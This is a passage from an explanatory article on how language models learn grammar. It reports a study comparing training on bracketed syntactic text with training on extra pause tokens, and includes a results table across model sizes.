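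Yang and colleagues avoided this by giving models a fresh input for each smaller problem and passing back only the answer. These models stayed accurate on much longer solutions. The equivalent for a nested sentence would be to interpret each clause separately, so that familiar words elsewhere could not influence the answer.

### Training with explicit syntax

If models learn structure unreliably from plain text, one remedy is to mark the structure in the training text. Syntactic language models learn to predict a sentence together with brackets that mark its phrases. "Cats chase mice" becomes something like "(S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)", where S stands for a sentence and VP for a verb phrase. An automatic parser adds the brackets to the training text.

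Wang, Tu and colleagues tested this idea on models with up to 1 billion parameters in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (October 2026). The brackets lengthen each sentence and give a model more positions at which to compute, so any improvement might come from the extra computation rather than the syntax. To check, the researchers also trained models on text with one or two meaningless "pause" tokens after every ordinary token.

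The table gives the results for the largest models, in percent. The second column of scores comes from the grammatical tests that Hu, Gauthier and colleagues assembled, and the last column averages scores on 11 tasks such as question answering and commonsense reasoning.

| Training text | BLiMP | Hu and colleagues' tests | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 79.7 | 88.0 | 53.2 |
| One pause per token | 80.8 | 86.5 | 55.2 |
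| Two pauses per token | 80.4 | 86.6 | 55.8 |
| Brackets | 81.8 | 90.0 | 53.6 |
| Brackets, closing ones doubled | 81.0 | 89.0 | 55.9 |

Brackets improved grammar scores by only about 1 to 2 points over plain text. On the other tasks, neither bracketed model did better than the model with two pauses. At that scale, explicit syntax had no clear general advantage over giving the model more computation.

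The brackets had improved grammar much more in smaller models. With 500 million parameters, the same two kinds of brackets raised the BLiMP score from 72.3 percent to 82.8 percent for one kind and 83.7 percent for the other, while pauses made hardly any difference. With 100 million parameters, placing the brackets randomly lowered the score to 67.8 percent, below the 70.8 percent for plain text, so the smaller models were benefiting from the structure the brackets marked.

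The larger models may have needed less help because of their size, or because they had trained on over a hundred times as much text, from a much wider range of sources than the BBC news articles used for the smaller ones. The study can't separate these explanations. Either way, a model trained on enough plain text learned most of the grammar that the smaller models had learned from the brackets. This may not hold for deep nesting, which BLiMP doesn't test and which is rare even in very large text collections.
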